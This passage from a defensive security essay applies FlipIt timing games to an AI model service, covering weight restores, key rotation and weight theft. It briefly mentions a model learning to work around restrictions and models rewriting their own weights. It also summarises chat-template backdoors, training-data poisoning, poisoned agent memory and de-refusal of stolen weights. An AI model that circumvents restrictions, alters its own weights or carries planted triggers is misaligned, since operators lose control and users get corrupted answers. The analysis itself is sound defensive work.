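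4. Record which version should be running. An old release still has a valid signature, so a signature check alone would not stop an intruder from putting back an outdated version with a known flaw.
5. Check the hashes before each restore, on a machine that isn't part of the serving system.

The operator should also practise restoring from the offline copy, because an incomplete or unreadable copy would be useless when it was needed.

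Signing protects a file only against changes made after it is signed, so the operator also needs records of where the file came from. Downloaded models often lack these records. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, a format that packs a quantized model and its settings into one file. People other than the developer often convert a model to this format and republish it without signatures or a record of who handled it. An operator who uses such a download as its reference copy may be preserving someone else's alteration.

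### Compromised software around intact weights

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues altered a single instruction in a mathematical library in accelerator memory, without changing the weights. The accuracy of five image models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. A hash of the weights would still have matched, and reloading only the weights would have left the altered library in place.

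The same attack then took full control of the computer that housed the card. An intruder with that much access also controls the program that carries out restores, and could make it report success without replacing anything. The operator therefore has to start the rebuild and check the result from outside the machine.

Fogel and colleagues studied a smaller target, the chat template, which is a short program that formats the conversation for the model. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights. They added hidden instructions to the template that took effect only when a user's message contained a particular phrase. Across 18 models, the phrase reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and there was no measurable change when it was absent.

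A reload doesn't remove an altered template, because the template is part of the file. Hugging Face's security scans didn't flag the altered files. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the template with the developer's official version, though this also flags the many harmless changes organisations make to their own templates. An operator can avoid those false alarms by recording a hash of its approved template and checking against that instead.

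Karvonen and colleagues tested replaying conversations on a trusted copy, but this method could miss the attack. If the trusted copy uses the same altered template, it will reproduce the altered answers, so the operator needs to obtain its template separately. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes one method that does check the prompt, called TOPLOC. The server records fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations, which a verifier can use to detect a changed prompt as well as a changed model.

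Accidental faults show how long a software problem can go undiagnosed. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude began reporting worse answers. The decline looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but it came from three separate infrastructure bugs. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes and deployed fixes, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would probably change the answers less noticeably.

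### What refreshing virtual machines can and can't clean

The established way to deal with compromised software is to discard the whole machine. The owner of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a physical one, can replace it with a fresh copy made from a clean image. Bowers and colleagues estimate that this takes a couple of minutes, while cleaning a physical machine means wiping it and reinstalling all its software. They recommend virtual machines to reduce the defender's move cost.

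A lower move cost can make up for unreliable restores. If restores work half the time, the operator in the running example has to restore every 6.7 days to deter a blind attacker, which uses 7.5% of its time in control. If refreshing virtual machines reduced the move cost from 0.5 days to 0.05, the same schedule would use 0.75%. Each new machine would still have to load the weights, so the saving may be smaller for a large model service.

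Refreshing a virtual machine does not change the physical computer it runs on. An intruder who controls that computer, as in *GPUBreach*, could compromise each new virtual machine as it starts. The operator would then have to move the service to other hardware or reinstall the physical computer's software too.

Engineers can also rebuild a machine image from source code they can read. Weights have no such source, and rebuilding them means retraining the model. An operator can therefore check a clean software image much more thoroughly than a clean set of weights.

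A refresh removes only what is stored on the machine itself. A model service usually keeps other data elsewhere, such as customers' files, saved instructions, documents the model can search and cached calculations. If the operator keeps the cache through a restore, a corrupted cache block can keep affecting every request that reuses it.

Restoring the weights may not return control of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, because the agent may store notes for later sessions. If an attacker has written instructions into those notes, the restored model will read them the next time it starts work. The attacker then regains influence without making another move, so a restore schedule based on the cost of a first takeover won't deter the attacker.

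The operator can delete the notes or go back to a version from before the takeover, but either choice also loses useful notes. A dated history of changes, with the origin of each, would let the operator remove only the suspect entries. Work that has already left the system is harder to recall. In one of Fogel and colleagues' demonstrations, a compromised group of coding agents passed malicious code to downstream users, and restoring the agents would not have removed it from those users' computers.

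### Restores that remove part of the attacker's hold

An intruder who keeps some notes, passwords or knowledge of the system after a restore doesn't have to start from nothing. *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) adapts FlipIt to this situation. The defender restores every δ days. The attacker sees each restore and immediately starts a new attack, which takes a random time T to complete. The attacker's control of the system grows steadily during that time, and even partial control benefits the attacker.

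Each restore leaves the attacker with a fraction r of the hold it had. If it had complete control before the restore, its hold t days afterwards is

r + (1 − r)t/T,

until it regains complete control at time T. Its average hold during the attack is (1 + r)/2. If a restore removes everything (r = 0), the defender keeps half the system on average while the attack is under way. If the attacker retains half its hold, the defender keeps only a quarter.

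If the next restore arrives before the attack is complete, the attacker's hold reaches only δ/T, and the attacker keeps a fraction r of that. In this model, frequent restores therefore keep the attacker's hold small, even though none removes it completely. But no restore can recover information already leaked.

Farhang and Grossklags assume that the defender doesn't know r, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They also assume r stays the same throughout the game and attack times are exponentially distributed. Their payoff formulas can be applied to the running example with attacks that take 5 days on average and an attacker who always starts again.

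| What the attacker keeps after a restore | Operator's best interval | Operator's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2 days | 0.36 |
| Half its hold, on average | 2.0 days | 0.25 |

Incomplete removal lowers the operator's benefit by almost a third but hardly changes the best interval, so the operator would gain more by making each restore more thorough than by adjusting the schedule. That might mean replacing passwords and checking stored notes whenever the weights are restored.

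In the paper's examples, attacks take 3.3 units of time on average. Farhang and Grossklags report a best interval of 0.87 when a restore costs 0.2, and 1.47 when it costs 0.4. They report that defending is no longer worthwhile at a cost of 0.7. However, their payoff formulas give slightly longer intervals and a small positive benefit at 0.7, which becomes negative only when the cost passes about 0.92.

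Like Laszka and colleagues' game, this one has no stable outcome if the defender's best interval is short enough to make attacking unprofitable. Announcing a schedule and keeping to it should help here too, though Farhang and Grossklags don't analyse that option.

### Planted behaviour in the reference copy

A restore can also bring the problem back. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a triggered behaviour before the weights are finished, so the copy that the operator hashes, signs and stores offline will already contain it. Fogel and colleagues compare ways to plant hidden instructions, and list poisoned training among those that survive a reload and pass the scans run by sites that distribute models.

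All the copies share the fault, so q is zero for every restore. The attacker makes one move, during training, and benefits for as long as the operator uses the model. Suppose the poisoning takes effort worth 100 days of control and the model stays in service for 400 days. If the attacker can use the planted behaviour at any time, its benefit is (400 − 100)/400 = 0.75, however often the operator restores the weights.

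Poisoning requires access to the training process or its data, which may be much harder to get than access to a serving machine. For each version, the operator should record the training data, the code, the earlier model it started from and the people who approved it. If, for example, a data source later turns out to be poisoned, the operator can use these records of origin to find every version that learned from it, directly or through an earlier model.

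The operator may be able to restore a version of the model from before the poisoning, but only if it has kept several generations of copies and they go back far enough. If poisoning took as long to discover as the breaches in *When to Invest in Security?*, a 20-day-old copy would predate the attack in only about a quarter of cases.

An older copy lacks recent improvements, but the loss may be acceptable. Suppose a six-month-old model is worth 5% less per day than the current one, and a clean replacement takes 30 days to train. Using the old model in the meantime would lose the operator the equivalent of 1.5 days of control. That is three times the loss from an ordinary restore, but less than the loss from leaving an intruder in control for two days.

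For routine restores, the newest trusted copy is still the sensible choice, since an operator that always used old copies would face this disadvantage every time. An operator who goes back to older weights should still run them on up-to-date software, because old serving software may contain flaws that its makers have since fixed. If the poisoned data went into the first stage of training, every later version may have inherited the behaviour, and only training a new model from clean data would remove it.

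### When the model itself is the problem

A model may also have learned something undesirable in ordinary training, such as working around restrictions to finish a task. The restored copy has the same weights as the running one, so it will tend to do the same things in the same circumstances. FlipIt doesn't describe this situation well, because there is no takeover for a restore to reverse.

A restart can still end an episode of bad behaviour that depends on what has built up since the previous restart, such as a long conversation or a set of stored notes. Suppose the time from a clean start to the next episode is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 days, and each episode lasts until the next restart. The formula for a slow attacker then applies. Clearing everything every 3 days would leave the service misbehaving 25% of the time, and clearing it daily would reduce that to about 9%.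 If the behaviour can appear in the first conversation after a restart, restarting more often won't prevent it.

A restore would also undo any changes the model had made to its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* includes sessions in which models worked on their own weights with tools the researchers had given them. A restored model would have the same ability and tendencies as before, so it might make the same changes again. To prevent that, the operator would have to take away its write access, retrain it or replace it with a different model.

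## Key rotation, and thefts that no later move can undo

A new key shuts an intruder out from then on, but neither a new key nor a weight restore can take back what the intruder has already read or copied.

### What a new key takes back

The effect of a rotation depends on what the old key did.

| Stolen key | What rotation stops | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | New logins and requests with that key | Data already read, and any extra accounts the thief has created |
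| Signing key | New forgeries, once every system that checks signatures rejects the old key | Whatever the earlier forgeries gave access to |
| Decryption key | Reading files that the operator encrypts with the new key | The power to read any copied file that the old key opens |

Rotation can still help against a thief who has only half of what is needed. Suppose an intruder copies an encrypted weight file in March but not its key. In April the operator encrypts the weights again under a new key and destroys the old one. An intruder who steals the new key in June can't open the March file with it. If the intruder took both the file and the key in March, the April rotation came too late. (A thief can also keep an encrypted file in the hope that someone, perhaps with AI's help, will break the encryption.)

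An epoch is the time between two key changes. Van Dijk and colleagues describe the aim of changing keys as stopping a theft in one epoch from exposing the keys of other epochs. Forward-secure schemes protect the keys of past epochs but not future ones. Key-insulated and intrusion-resilient schemes protect both, but they involve a second party in every update.

The theft of a signing key is easier to notice than the theft of a decryption key. A thief can decrypt intercepted messages without leaving a trace, but has to show a forged signature to someone, who may find the message odd or ask the supposed signer about it. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a version of the game in which each use of a stolen signing key may reveal the theft.

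### What it takes to make key theft unprofitable

Bowers and colleagues consider a company with 10,000 keys, each of which opens one employee's document directory. Replacing a key costs the company about $1. While an attacker holds a key, the company loses $200 a year and the attacker gains $4. A break-in costs the attacker $10,000, however many keys it yields.

An attacker who takes every key gains $40,000 a year, so they need three months of control (k1) to recover the $10,000. Under the drop-out thresholds for periodic play, the company has to rotate its keys slightly more often than every three months to deter an observing attacker, and slightly more often than every six months (2k1) to deter a blind one. The first schedule costs about $4 per key per year and the second about $2, to protect access worth $200.

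These low figures depend on the thief gaining one fiftieth of what the company loses. If the thief also gained $200 per key per year, they would recover the cost of a break-in in 1.8 days. Rotating that often would cost the company $200 per key per year, as much as the access is worth. Bowers and colleagues derived the $200 from a survey that put the cost of responding to a breach at $204 per stolen record, and they treated this one-time expense as a yearly loss.

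They then suppose that a cloud provider manages the keys and is better at spotting theft. Each stolen key has an independent chance r of giving the thief away, and a thief who is caught gains nothing. The expected gain from taking n keys, in dollars per year, is

4n(1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 1/10,000, the best n is about 10,000, so the attacker still takes every key. But it escapes detection only 37% of the time, which reduces its expected gain to about $14,700 a year. The break-in now takes 0.68 years to pay for itself, so the company can rotate its keys every 248 days instead of every three months, at a cost of $1.47 per key per year.

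The chance of detection is tiny for one key but 63% for the whole theft, assuming each key gives a separate chance of detection. An intruder who copies the entire key store in one operation may face a single chance of 1 in 10,000, which would hardly change the three-month schedule. The provider also has to catch the intruder before they read anything of value.

### The signing key that Microsoft stopped rotating

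In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, judged that the group was affiliated with China. Google's analysts have linked at least one entity tied to the group with the 2011 breach of RSA, one of the attacks that prompted FlipIt.

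Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens, which prove that a user has logged in, and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its system for business customers rotated keys automatically, but staff rotated the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to that manual process. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

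In FlipIt's terms, Microsoft stopped moving because a move had proved very costly. An operator who calculates k0 only from the staff time for a routine rotation underestimates it, because a rotation occasionally takes down the service. Automating and rehearsing rotations reduces both the staff time and the risk of an outage.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open business accounts too, so one theft gave access to essentially any mailbox in the service. The group took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

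The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, through unusual entries in a log available only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft hadn't detected the forged tokens itself. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, although it also says Microsoft recognised the forgeries only on 26 June. Microsoft also had to clear cached data in other systems so that credentials derived from the key would stop working.

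The group began phishing to get back in almost immediately after losing access. This is one case, but it supports the assumption that an intruder soon notices a rotation. The rotation couldn't undo the theft of the 60,000 emails, but it forced the group to change methods, which is worth something even when an attacker doesn't give up.

Nobody has established how or when the group obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and suspects a link to the group's intrusion into its corporate network between April and August 2021, but has no specific evidence of one. If the group stole the key during that intrusion, it may have had the key for nearly two years before the known attacks. The Board concludes that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up its rotations, finished automating them or set up an alert for old keys. Invalidating the key would have stopped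 thieves who had only that key, but perhaps not thieves who could return to steal its replacement.

The Board recommends frequent automatic rotation, such as monthly, with monitoring to check that it happens. It also recommends measures that make each theft less valuable. A provider can give each customer a separate key, or keep a record of every token it issues and reject any token that isn't in the record. To a government intelligence service, a month of senior officials' email is probably worth far more than the effort of stealing a key, so monthly rotation alone is unlikely to deter it. Limiting what each key opens reduces the loss even if the thief steals another key.

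The operator of an AI service could likewise use separate keys for different customers, model versions and groups of machines. It should keep its logs for longer than its keys. Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before the published date of 15 May. The Board advises keeping records of access to a key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards.

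### Shorter certificates and longer-lived passwords

The organisations that run the web's certificate system are also moving towards more frequent, automated replacement. A web certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular site. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces the longest permitted certificate lifetime in steps. Twenty-five certificate issuers voted for it, as did all four of the voting companies whose software relies on certificates. Five issuers abstained, and no member voted against it.

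Hicks, in *47 day certificates*, gives the timetable for new certificates, and the first step is already in force.

| Issued from | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025), the university's certificate provider is due to shorten certificate lifetimes to 90 days at the end of 2026, so some sites will have to renew more often.

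If a thief steals a site's key at a random moment and the site changes the key at each renewal, the average time until the stolen key's certificate expires falls from 199 days to 23.5. A site that puts the same key into the new certificate gets none of this protection. The ballot is also meant to keep the information in certificates current. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) describes a cut from 398 days to 10 in how long an issuer can rely on an earlier check that an applicant controls a domain.

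FlipIt's formulas give a rough test of when such a change makes sense. Against a slow, blind attacker, the best rate of moves is √(α1/(2k0)). Shortening the interval from 398 days to 47 means renewing about 8.5 times as often. If the old interval was the best one and the attack rate stays the same, the shorter interval is worthwhile only if each renewal takes about 1/72 of the resources it used to. Replacing an hour of an administrator's work with an automatic process could plausibly save that much. A site that still renews by hand would face 8.5 times the work and a higher risk of an outage from a forgotten renewal.

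NIST, the US standards agency, however, has advised against routine password changes since 2017. Under the 2025 revision of its digital identity guidelines, compliant services must not require routine changes, but must force a change if there is evidence of a compromise. NIST reasons that people who expect to change a password soon choose a weaker one, then make the next one similar.

In 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter measured how often they could guess a user's new password from an earlier one. They used more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their passwords every three months. They found the new password within five online guesses for 17% of accounts. With a stolen file of scrambled passwords to test guesses against, they succeeded for 41%, in about three seconds each. They could study only accounts for which they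 had already cracked an earlier password, so people with very strong passwords are probably under-represented.

In FlipIt every move succeeds, and so does every reset in the password analysis that recommended random reset dates. The North Carolina results imply that many resets fail, probably repeatedly for the same people, who keep changing a password in the same way. Randomly generated keys don't have this problem, because the old key gives no clue to the new one. NIST's advice on passwords is therefore no reason to leave a service's signing keys in place.

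### Why FlipIt's score leaves out a single theft

All these schedules limit how long a thief can use a key, but they don't help against a thief who needs it only once. FlipIt's payoff is a long-run average, so such a theft has no effect on it, however large the loss.

Suppose the theft of a model's weights does damage worth 100 days of control. Averaged over ten years, that is about 0.027 per day. Over a hundred years it is 0.0027, and it approaches zero as the period grows. A safeguard that prevents the theft but uses up 1% of the operator's control lowers the benefit by 0.01 per day, however long the period. The unprotected service therefore has the higher long-run benefit, even if the damage is worth a million days.

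Benefit therefore can't rank defences against theft. It is still reasonable for comparing restore schedules when only control of the service matters. To include theft, the operator has to count thefts that recur or give earlier losses more weight than later ones.

### Thefts that can happen again

Some thefts are worth repeating. A model service collects new conversations every day, so an intruder who has copied last month's can come back for this month's. The calculation below extends FlipIt to include such repeated thefts, but nobody has tested this extension.

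Let L be the value to the attacker of what it copies on each takeover, measured in days of control like k1. An observing attacker who strikes right after every restore gains δ days of control plus L, and each takeover takes effort worth k1. Its benefit is

β1 = 1 + (L − k1)/δ.

This is negative only if δ is below k1 − L. A blind attacker gets half an interval of control on average, so its limit on δ is 2(k1 − L). The table gives both limits for the running example, where k1 is 10 days and each restore takes 0.5 days of control from the operator.

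| Value of each theft (L) | Longest interval that deters an observing attacker | Control given up to restores | Longest interval that deters a blind attacker | Control given up to restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 10 days | 5% | 20 days | 2.5% |
| 3 days | 7 days | 7.1% | 14 days | 3.6% |
| 5 days | 5 days | 10% | 10 days | 5% |
| 9 days | 1 day | 50% | 2 days | 25% |
| 10 days or more | None | – | None | – |

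Once L reaches k1, the theft alone covers the cost of the break-in, and no schedule can deter the attacker. In Bowers and colleagues' example, copying documents worth as little as $1 per key at the moment of the break-in would cover the whole $10,000, so the three-month rotation would no longer deter anyone.

Frequent restores can even help a thief whose L exceeds k1. For example, a criminal might sell each stolen key for a flat price worth 12 days of control. The criminal's benefit is 1.1 if the operator rotates keys every 20 days, but 1.4 if the operator rotates them every 5 days, because buyers must pay for a new key after each rotation.

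The operator has some influence over L when the thief is stealing users' data. Suppose each day's stored conversations are worth 0.1 days of control to the thief. If the operator deletes conversations after 30 days, a thief who returns once a month finds a new set each time, and L is 3. If the operator keeps them for 100 days, L is 10 for a thief who returns every 100 days, and no restore schedule makes the attack unprofitable. Deleting them after 10 days would reduce L to 1, and restoring slightly more often than every 9 days would then make the attack unprofitable.

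The damage to the operator and its users may be much greater than L. A private medical conversation, for example, may matter a great deal to the person who wrote it even if it is worth nothing to a thief. The operator should be willing to spend more to reach the interval at which the thief gives up when the damage is greater, although the interval itself stays the same.

### What discounting changes

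A theft that can happen only once needs a different model, one that discounts the future. A day of control next year then counts for less than a day now, and an early loss keeps its weight however long the game lasts. Van Dijk and colleagues considered discounting but used the long-run average because it was simpler. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues worked out the consequences of discounting in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*.

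If the value of control falls at a rate ρ per day, permanent control from today is worth 1/ρ days of control at today's value. A model whose value halves every 200 days has a ρ of about 0.0035, so permanent control of it is worth about 289 days. A theft today that does damage worth 100 days of control takes away 35% of that total. The same theft 200 days from now, when the model is worth half as much, takes away about 17%.

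If a safeguard requires the operator to give up 1% of control permanently, that is equivalent to losing 2.9 days of control today. Against an immediate theft worth 100 days, the safeguard is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least about three percentage points. This threshold depends on the discount rate. If the model's value halved only every 50 years, the safeguard would not be worthwhile even if it prevented a theft that was otherwise certain, because the operator would give up 1% of control for decades to avoid a single loss.

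Discounting gives the defender less reason to move than in the original game, because the defender starts in control, when the resource is most valuable. It also discourages attacks, because the attacker spends resources on a takeover at once and collects the gains later, when they are worth less. But an attacker who does decide to attack has a reason to do so early. Merlevede and colleagues find that discounting always makes the defender's best reply slower, but can make the attacker's faster or slower.

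An attacker may also stay away from a resource that nobody defends. In the original game somebody always attacks it, because one takeover brings endless control. With discounting, endless control is worth only 1/ρ, so an attacker whose move cost is higher never moves, even if it can watch the defender. In the running example, the attacker's move cost is 10 days, far below the 289 days that endless control is worth. The attacker would stay away from an undefended service only if the service's value to the attacker halved in less than a week.

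With discounting, the game can also have as many as three equilibria instead of one. In one of Merlevede and colleagues' examples, the defender values the future far less than the attacker does. In the first equilibrium, the defender never moves and gets zero, while the attacker gets 0.94. In the second, both players move and get about 0.69 and 0.67. In the third, they move much faster and get 0.38 and 0.09. Players who know the move costs and discount rates still can't tell which equilibrium will occur.

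The proof that equal spacing beats every other renewal schedule no longer applies either. Against a defender who moves at exponentially distributed intervals, an attacker still does better with equal intervals than with exponential ones. Merlevede and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to the first attack, which comes on average after half an interval under the periodic schedule and after a full interval under the exponential one.

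### Copied weights

A stolen copy of a model gives the thief something like permanent control. Suppose that using the copy for a day is worth a fraction v of a day of control over the real service, and that this value declines at the rate ρ. The copy's total value is then v/ρ. The thief has no reason to steal the weights if the theft takes more effort than v/ρ, which is Merlevede and colleagues' condition for an undefended resource, applied to a copy. The formula doesn't include the interval between restores.

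If v is 1 and the model's value halves every 200 days, the operator would have to raise the effort of a theft from 10 days of control to more than 289. If the thief can get only a fifth as much from the copy, 58 days would be enough. An operator can therefore both make the weights harder to take and make the copy less useful.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to obtain its weights. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hardening the interfaces to the weights. It also recommends programmes against insider threats, and hardware that protects the weights while they are in use. The highest of its five security levels is meant to withstand the most capable states, and RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

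The size of the weights gives the operator another defence. A service that answers in text sends out far less data than its weights contain, so the operator can limit outgoing traffic without inconveniencing users. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. At one megabit per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. A thief who first compressed each 16-bit parameter to 4 bits would need about 23 days and get a slightly worse model.

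Restores do help while a theft is under way. The thief keeps the pieces already copied but has to break in again to get the rest. With restores every 10 days, a 93-day theft needs ten takeovers, which raises the total effort from the equivalent of 10 days of control to 100. Halving the permitted traffic would double the number of takeovers without any extra restores. Both effects disappear if the intruder can get back in easily or find a route that avoids the traffic limit.

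Rinberg and colleagues study an attack that uses one such route, the model's ordinary answers. Their defence replays the answers on a trusted machine. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it cut what the intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the original amount, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. It wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest output.

What a thief can do with stolen weights depends on who the thief is. A very large model needs several accelerators to hold its parameters, and many more to serve large numbers of users. A small criminal group might have to rent them from a company that could notice, while a government or a large firm may already own them. A thief also can't openly sell access to a model its owner would recognise, and doesn't get later improvements. The copy loses most of its value once other developers release models that are just as good.

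Other uses need little hardware or no customers. The thief can train the model further to remove its refusals, then run it where nobody monitors the requests. It can also search the copy for inputs that defeat the original's safeguards, trying as many as it likes without the operator seeing them. An operator that learns of a theft should therefore assume that someone is preparing such inputs and run the same search itself. Reloading the same weights would leave in place every weakness the thief found, so the operator needs to retrain the model, add filters around it or replace it sooner.

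## Systems with several parts to retake

In FlipIt, one move recovers everything, but the operator of a model service has several parts to recover: many replicas (copies of the model on separate machines), an update system that installs weights and software on them, and several keys that give access to the replicas and the update system. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several resources, each with its own move costs. It studies two rules for who controls the whole system. In the AND case the attacker must hold every resource, and in the OR case any one is enough.

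### The same date or separate dates

Suppose exporting the weights requires approval from two custodians, each with a separate signing key. This is an AND case, because a thief needs both keys to export anything. The operator rotates each key every 40 days, and a thief steals both at a random moment. If both keys change on the same day, the thief can use them for 20 days on average. If the operator instead alternates the same number of rotations, so that one of the keys changes every 20 days, the thief loses control at the next change, after 10 days on average.

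Suppose two servers can each read users' data, and one flaw lets an intruder into both. This is an OR case, so the intruder can keep reading until the operator has restored both servers. Alternating the restore dates here gives the intruder more time than restoring both servers at once.

| Dates of the two moves, each repeated every 40 days | Average takeover, AND | Average takeover, OR |
|---|---|---|
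| Same day | 20 days | 20 days |
| Independent random starting dates | 13.3 days | 26.7 days |
| Alternating | 10 days | 30 days |

If the intruder takes only one server, the takeover lasts 20 days on average under all three schedules. So in the OR case, moving together helps only when the attacker holds several parts at once.

Laszka and colleagues derive the attacker's share of the time for exponential schedules. In the AND case, the attacker generally does best to take all N parts together. If it does so at rate α1 and the defender retakes each part independently at rate α0, the attacker's share is

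α1/(α1 + Nα0).

When the attacker needs every part, the defender's rates for the parts add up, because retaking any one is enough. With two parts and equal rates, the attacker controls the system one third of the time if the defender retakes the parts independently and half the time if it always retakes both together. The OR case is the same game with the players exchanged, since the defender has to hold every part. At equal rates, an attacker who takes the two parts independently has control two thirds of the time if the defender retakes both together and three quarters of the time if it retakes them independently.

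Alternating dates also make it easier to deter a blind thief. Suppose stealing each custodian's key takes effort worth 10 days of control. If both keys change on the same day, the thief breaks even when the operator rotates them every 40 days. With alternating dates, the operator can leave each key in place for almost 80 days. After each change, the thief needs the new key but doesn't know which one changed, so half of its thefts are of the wrong key. At 80 days, the other half gain 20 days of control on average, so the average gain across all thefts is 10 days, equal to the effort of stealing a key.

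A thief who observes the rotations removes this advantage by stealing only the key that has just changed. To deter this thief, the operator has to rotate either one key every 10 days or both every 20 days, which is the same amount of work.

All this applies to separate keys. If the custodians hold pieces of a single key, the operator can refresh all the pieces together, after which old pieces can't be combined with new ones. To reconstruct the key, a thief has to collect enough pieces between two refreshes. If a thief succeeds, the operator has to replace the key itself.

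The parts may also differ in how hard they are to take. In one of Laszka and colleagues' AND examples, the defender has a fixed budget for two parts that cost the same to defend, but one costs the attacker twice as much to take. With periodic schedules, the defender does best to move 3.4 times as often on that part. The attacker needs both parts, so the defender gains most by making the attacker repeat the more expensive move. In the OR case, Laszka and colleagues advise keeping the defender's moves synchronised even when costs differ a lot, but at different rates. An operator could, for example, rotate an access key every 10 days and restore the servers at every second rotation.

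### When the attacker needs enough of the parts

In 2015, Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, in *Threshold FlipThem*, considered an attacker who needs t of n parts. A website may keep working, for instance, until two thirds of its servers are down. In their simplest version, the attacker takes one part at a time at random moments, and the defender retakes all of them together, also at random moments. The attacker is in control whenever at least the last t moves were its own, so its share of the time is

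(α1/(α0 + α1))^t.

The share of time the attacker controls the system depends on how many parts it needs, not on how many there are. If both players move equally often, that share is a half when the attacker needs one part and an eighth when it needs three.

Leslie and colleagues find that no equilibrium with attacks exists once taking a part costs the attacker more than 1/(t − 1) times what a full restore costs the defender, and they conclude that the attacker then won't play. Requiring two parts meets this condition in the running example, where a takeover costs 20 times as much as a restore, but the operator still can't stop restoring. Their calculations have the defender restoring at a token rate, which in the example would be once every 50 days. An attacker who took one part every 50 days would then hold two parts a quarter of the time, for a benefit of 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05.

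Their attacker is also weaker than an intruder who prepares first and then takes all t parts at once. The table gives the longest average interval between full restores that deters each kind of attacker, if taking each part requires effort worth 10 days of control.

| Parts the attacker needs | Attacker takes parts one at a time | Attacker takes them all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days |
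| 2 | 40 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 67.5 days | 30 days |
| 4 | 95 days | 40 days |

An operator should plan for the last column. Each extra part still adds 10 days, but only if the intruder has to make a separate effort for it.

Leslie and colleagues also study a defender who restores one randomly chosen part at a time. The attacker then controls each part with probability α1/(α0 + α1), independently of the others. The next table applies both versions to ten machines, with the attacker taking one machine every 10 days on average. The operator restores each machine every 20 days on average, either by restoring all ten together or by restoring one every two days.

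| Machines the attacker needs | Attacker's share, all restored together | Attacker's share, restored one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 84% |
| 2 | 44% | 52% |
| 3 | 30% | 22% |
| 5 | 13% | 1.5% |

Restoring together is better when the attacker needs one or two machines. When it needs three or more, restoring one by one is better, because the attacker rarely has time to collect that many. (The comparison slightly favours restoring one by one, since in that version the attacker picks machines at random and sometimes hits one it already holds.)

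### Spreading a limited effort

An operator with many parts may not have the staff or spare machines to restore all of them often enough. Zhang and colleagues limit the defender's total rate of moves across all machines and the number of machines the attacker can work on at a time. In one of their examples, five machines have values from 5 down to 1. As the attacker's capacity grows, the defender gives up some of the less valuable machines and protects the others more often.

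Spreading restores evenly can be a mistake. Suppose an operator has four equally valuable data stores and can restore just over one every 10 days. Each takeover requires effort that a blind attacker values at 10 days of control over that store. If the operator restores each store every 40 days, the attacker's best reply leaves the operator in control of each one only 35% of the time, the equivalent of holding 1.4 stores. If the operator instead restores two of the stores slightly more often than every 20 days, attacking those two is no longer worthwhile, so the operator keeps them and loses the other two.

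This works because the stores are separate, as Zhang and colleagues assume their machines are. If any one of the four let an intruder read all the data, protecting only two would achieve nothing. The operator would then have to keep the data in fewer places or find a way to restore all four stores with fewer resources.

### Which rule applies to which part

In a model service, the rule depends on what the intruder wants as well as on how the operator has built the system.

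| Parts | Attacker's aim | Rule | Dates of the defender's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two custodians' approval keys | Export the weights | AND | Separate |
| Replicas that can each read all users' data | Read the data | OR | Together |
| The same replicas | Shut down the service | Threshold | Staggered, if the service can lose several |
| Replicas, update system and deployment key | Stay in the service | OR | Together, and in the right order |

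Some intruders' aims fit none of these rules. For example, an intruder that wants to give users altered answers gains in proportion to the number of replicas it holds. Staggering makes no difference in this case, because the intruder holds each replica for half an interval on average, regardless of what happens to the others.

### A restore that leaves a stolen key working

A deployment key lets its holder install weights and software on the replicas. Suppose an intruder controls the replicas and has also stolen this key. On day 20 the operator reloads clean weights and rebuilds every replica. Within an hour, the intruder uses the key to reinstall the altered version and regains control. On day 30 the operator learns that the key was stolen and rotates it. The update system sends the new key to the replicas, which the intruder still controls, so the intruder gets the new key too.

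Each move replaced what it was meant to replace, but the operator had control for only an hour in ten days. In FlipThem, a part stays with the defender until the attacker spends the full effort of another move to retake it. Here, the intruder could use the part they still held to retake the other with almost no effort.

Doing the two jobs in the opposite order would fail too, if the new key reached a replica before the operator had rebuilt it. The solution is to split the rotation in two, by cancelling the old key early and issuing the new one late:

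1. Stop all deployments and cut the replicas off from the update system.
2. Cancel the old key, and check that every machine rejects it.
3. Rebuild the update system, and create the new key on a clean machine.
4. Rebuild the replicas and load the weights from the reference copy.
5. Give the new key only to rebuilt machines, and reconnect them.

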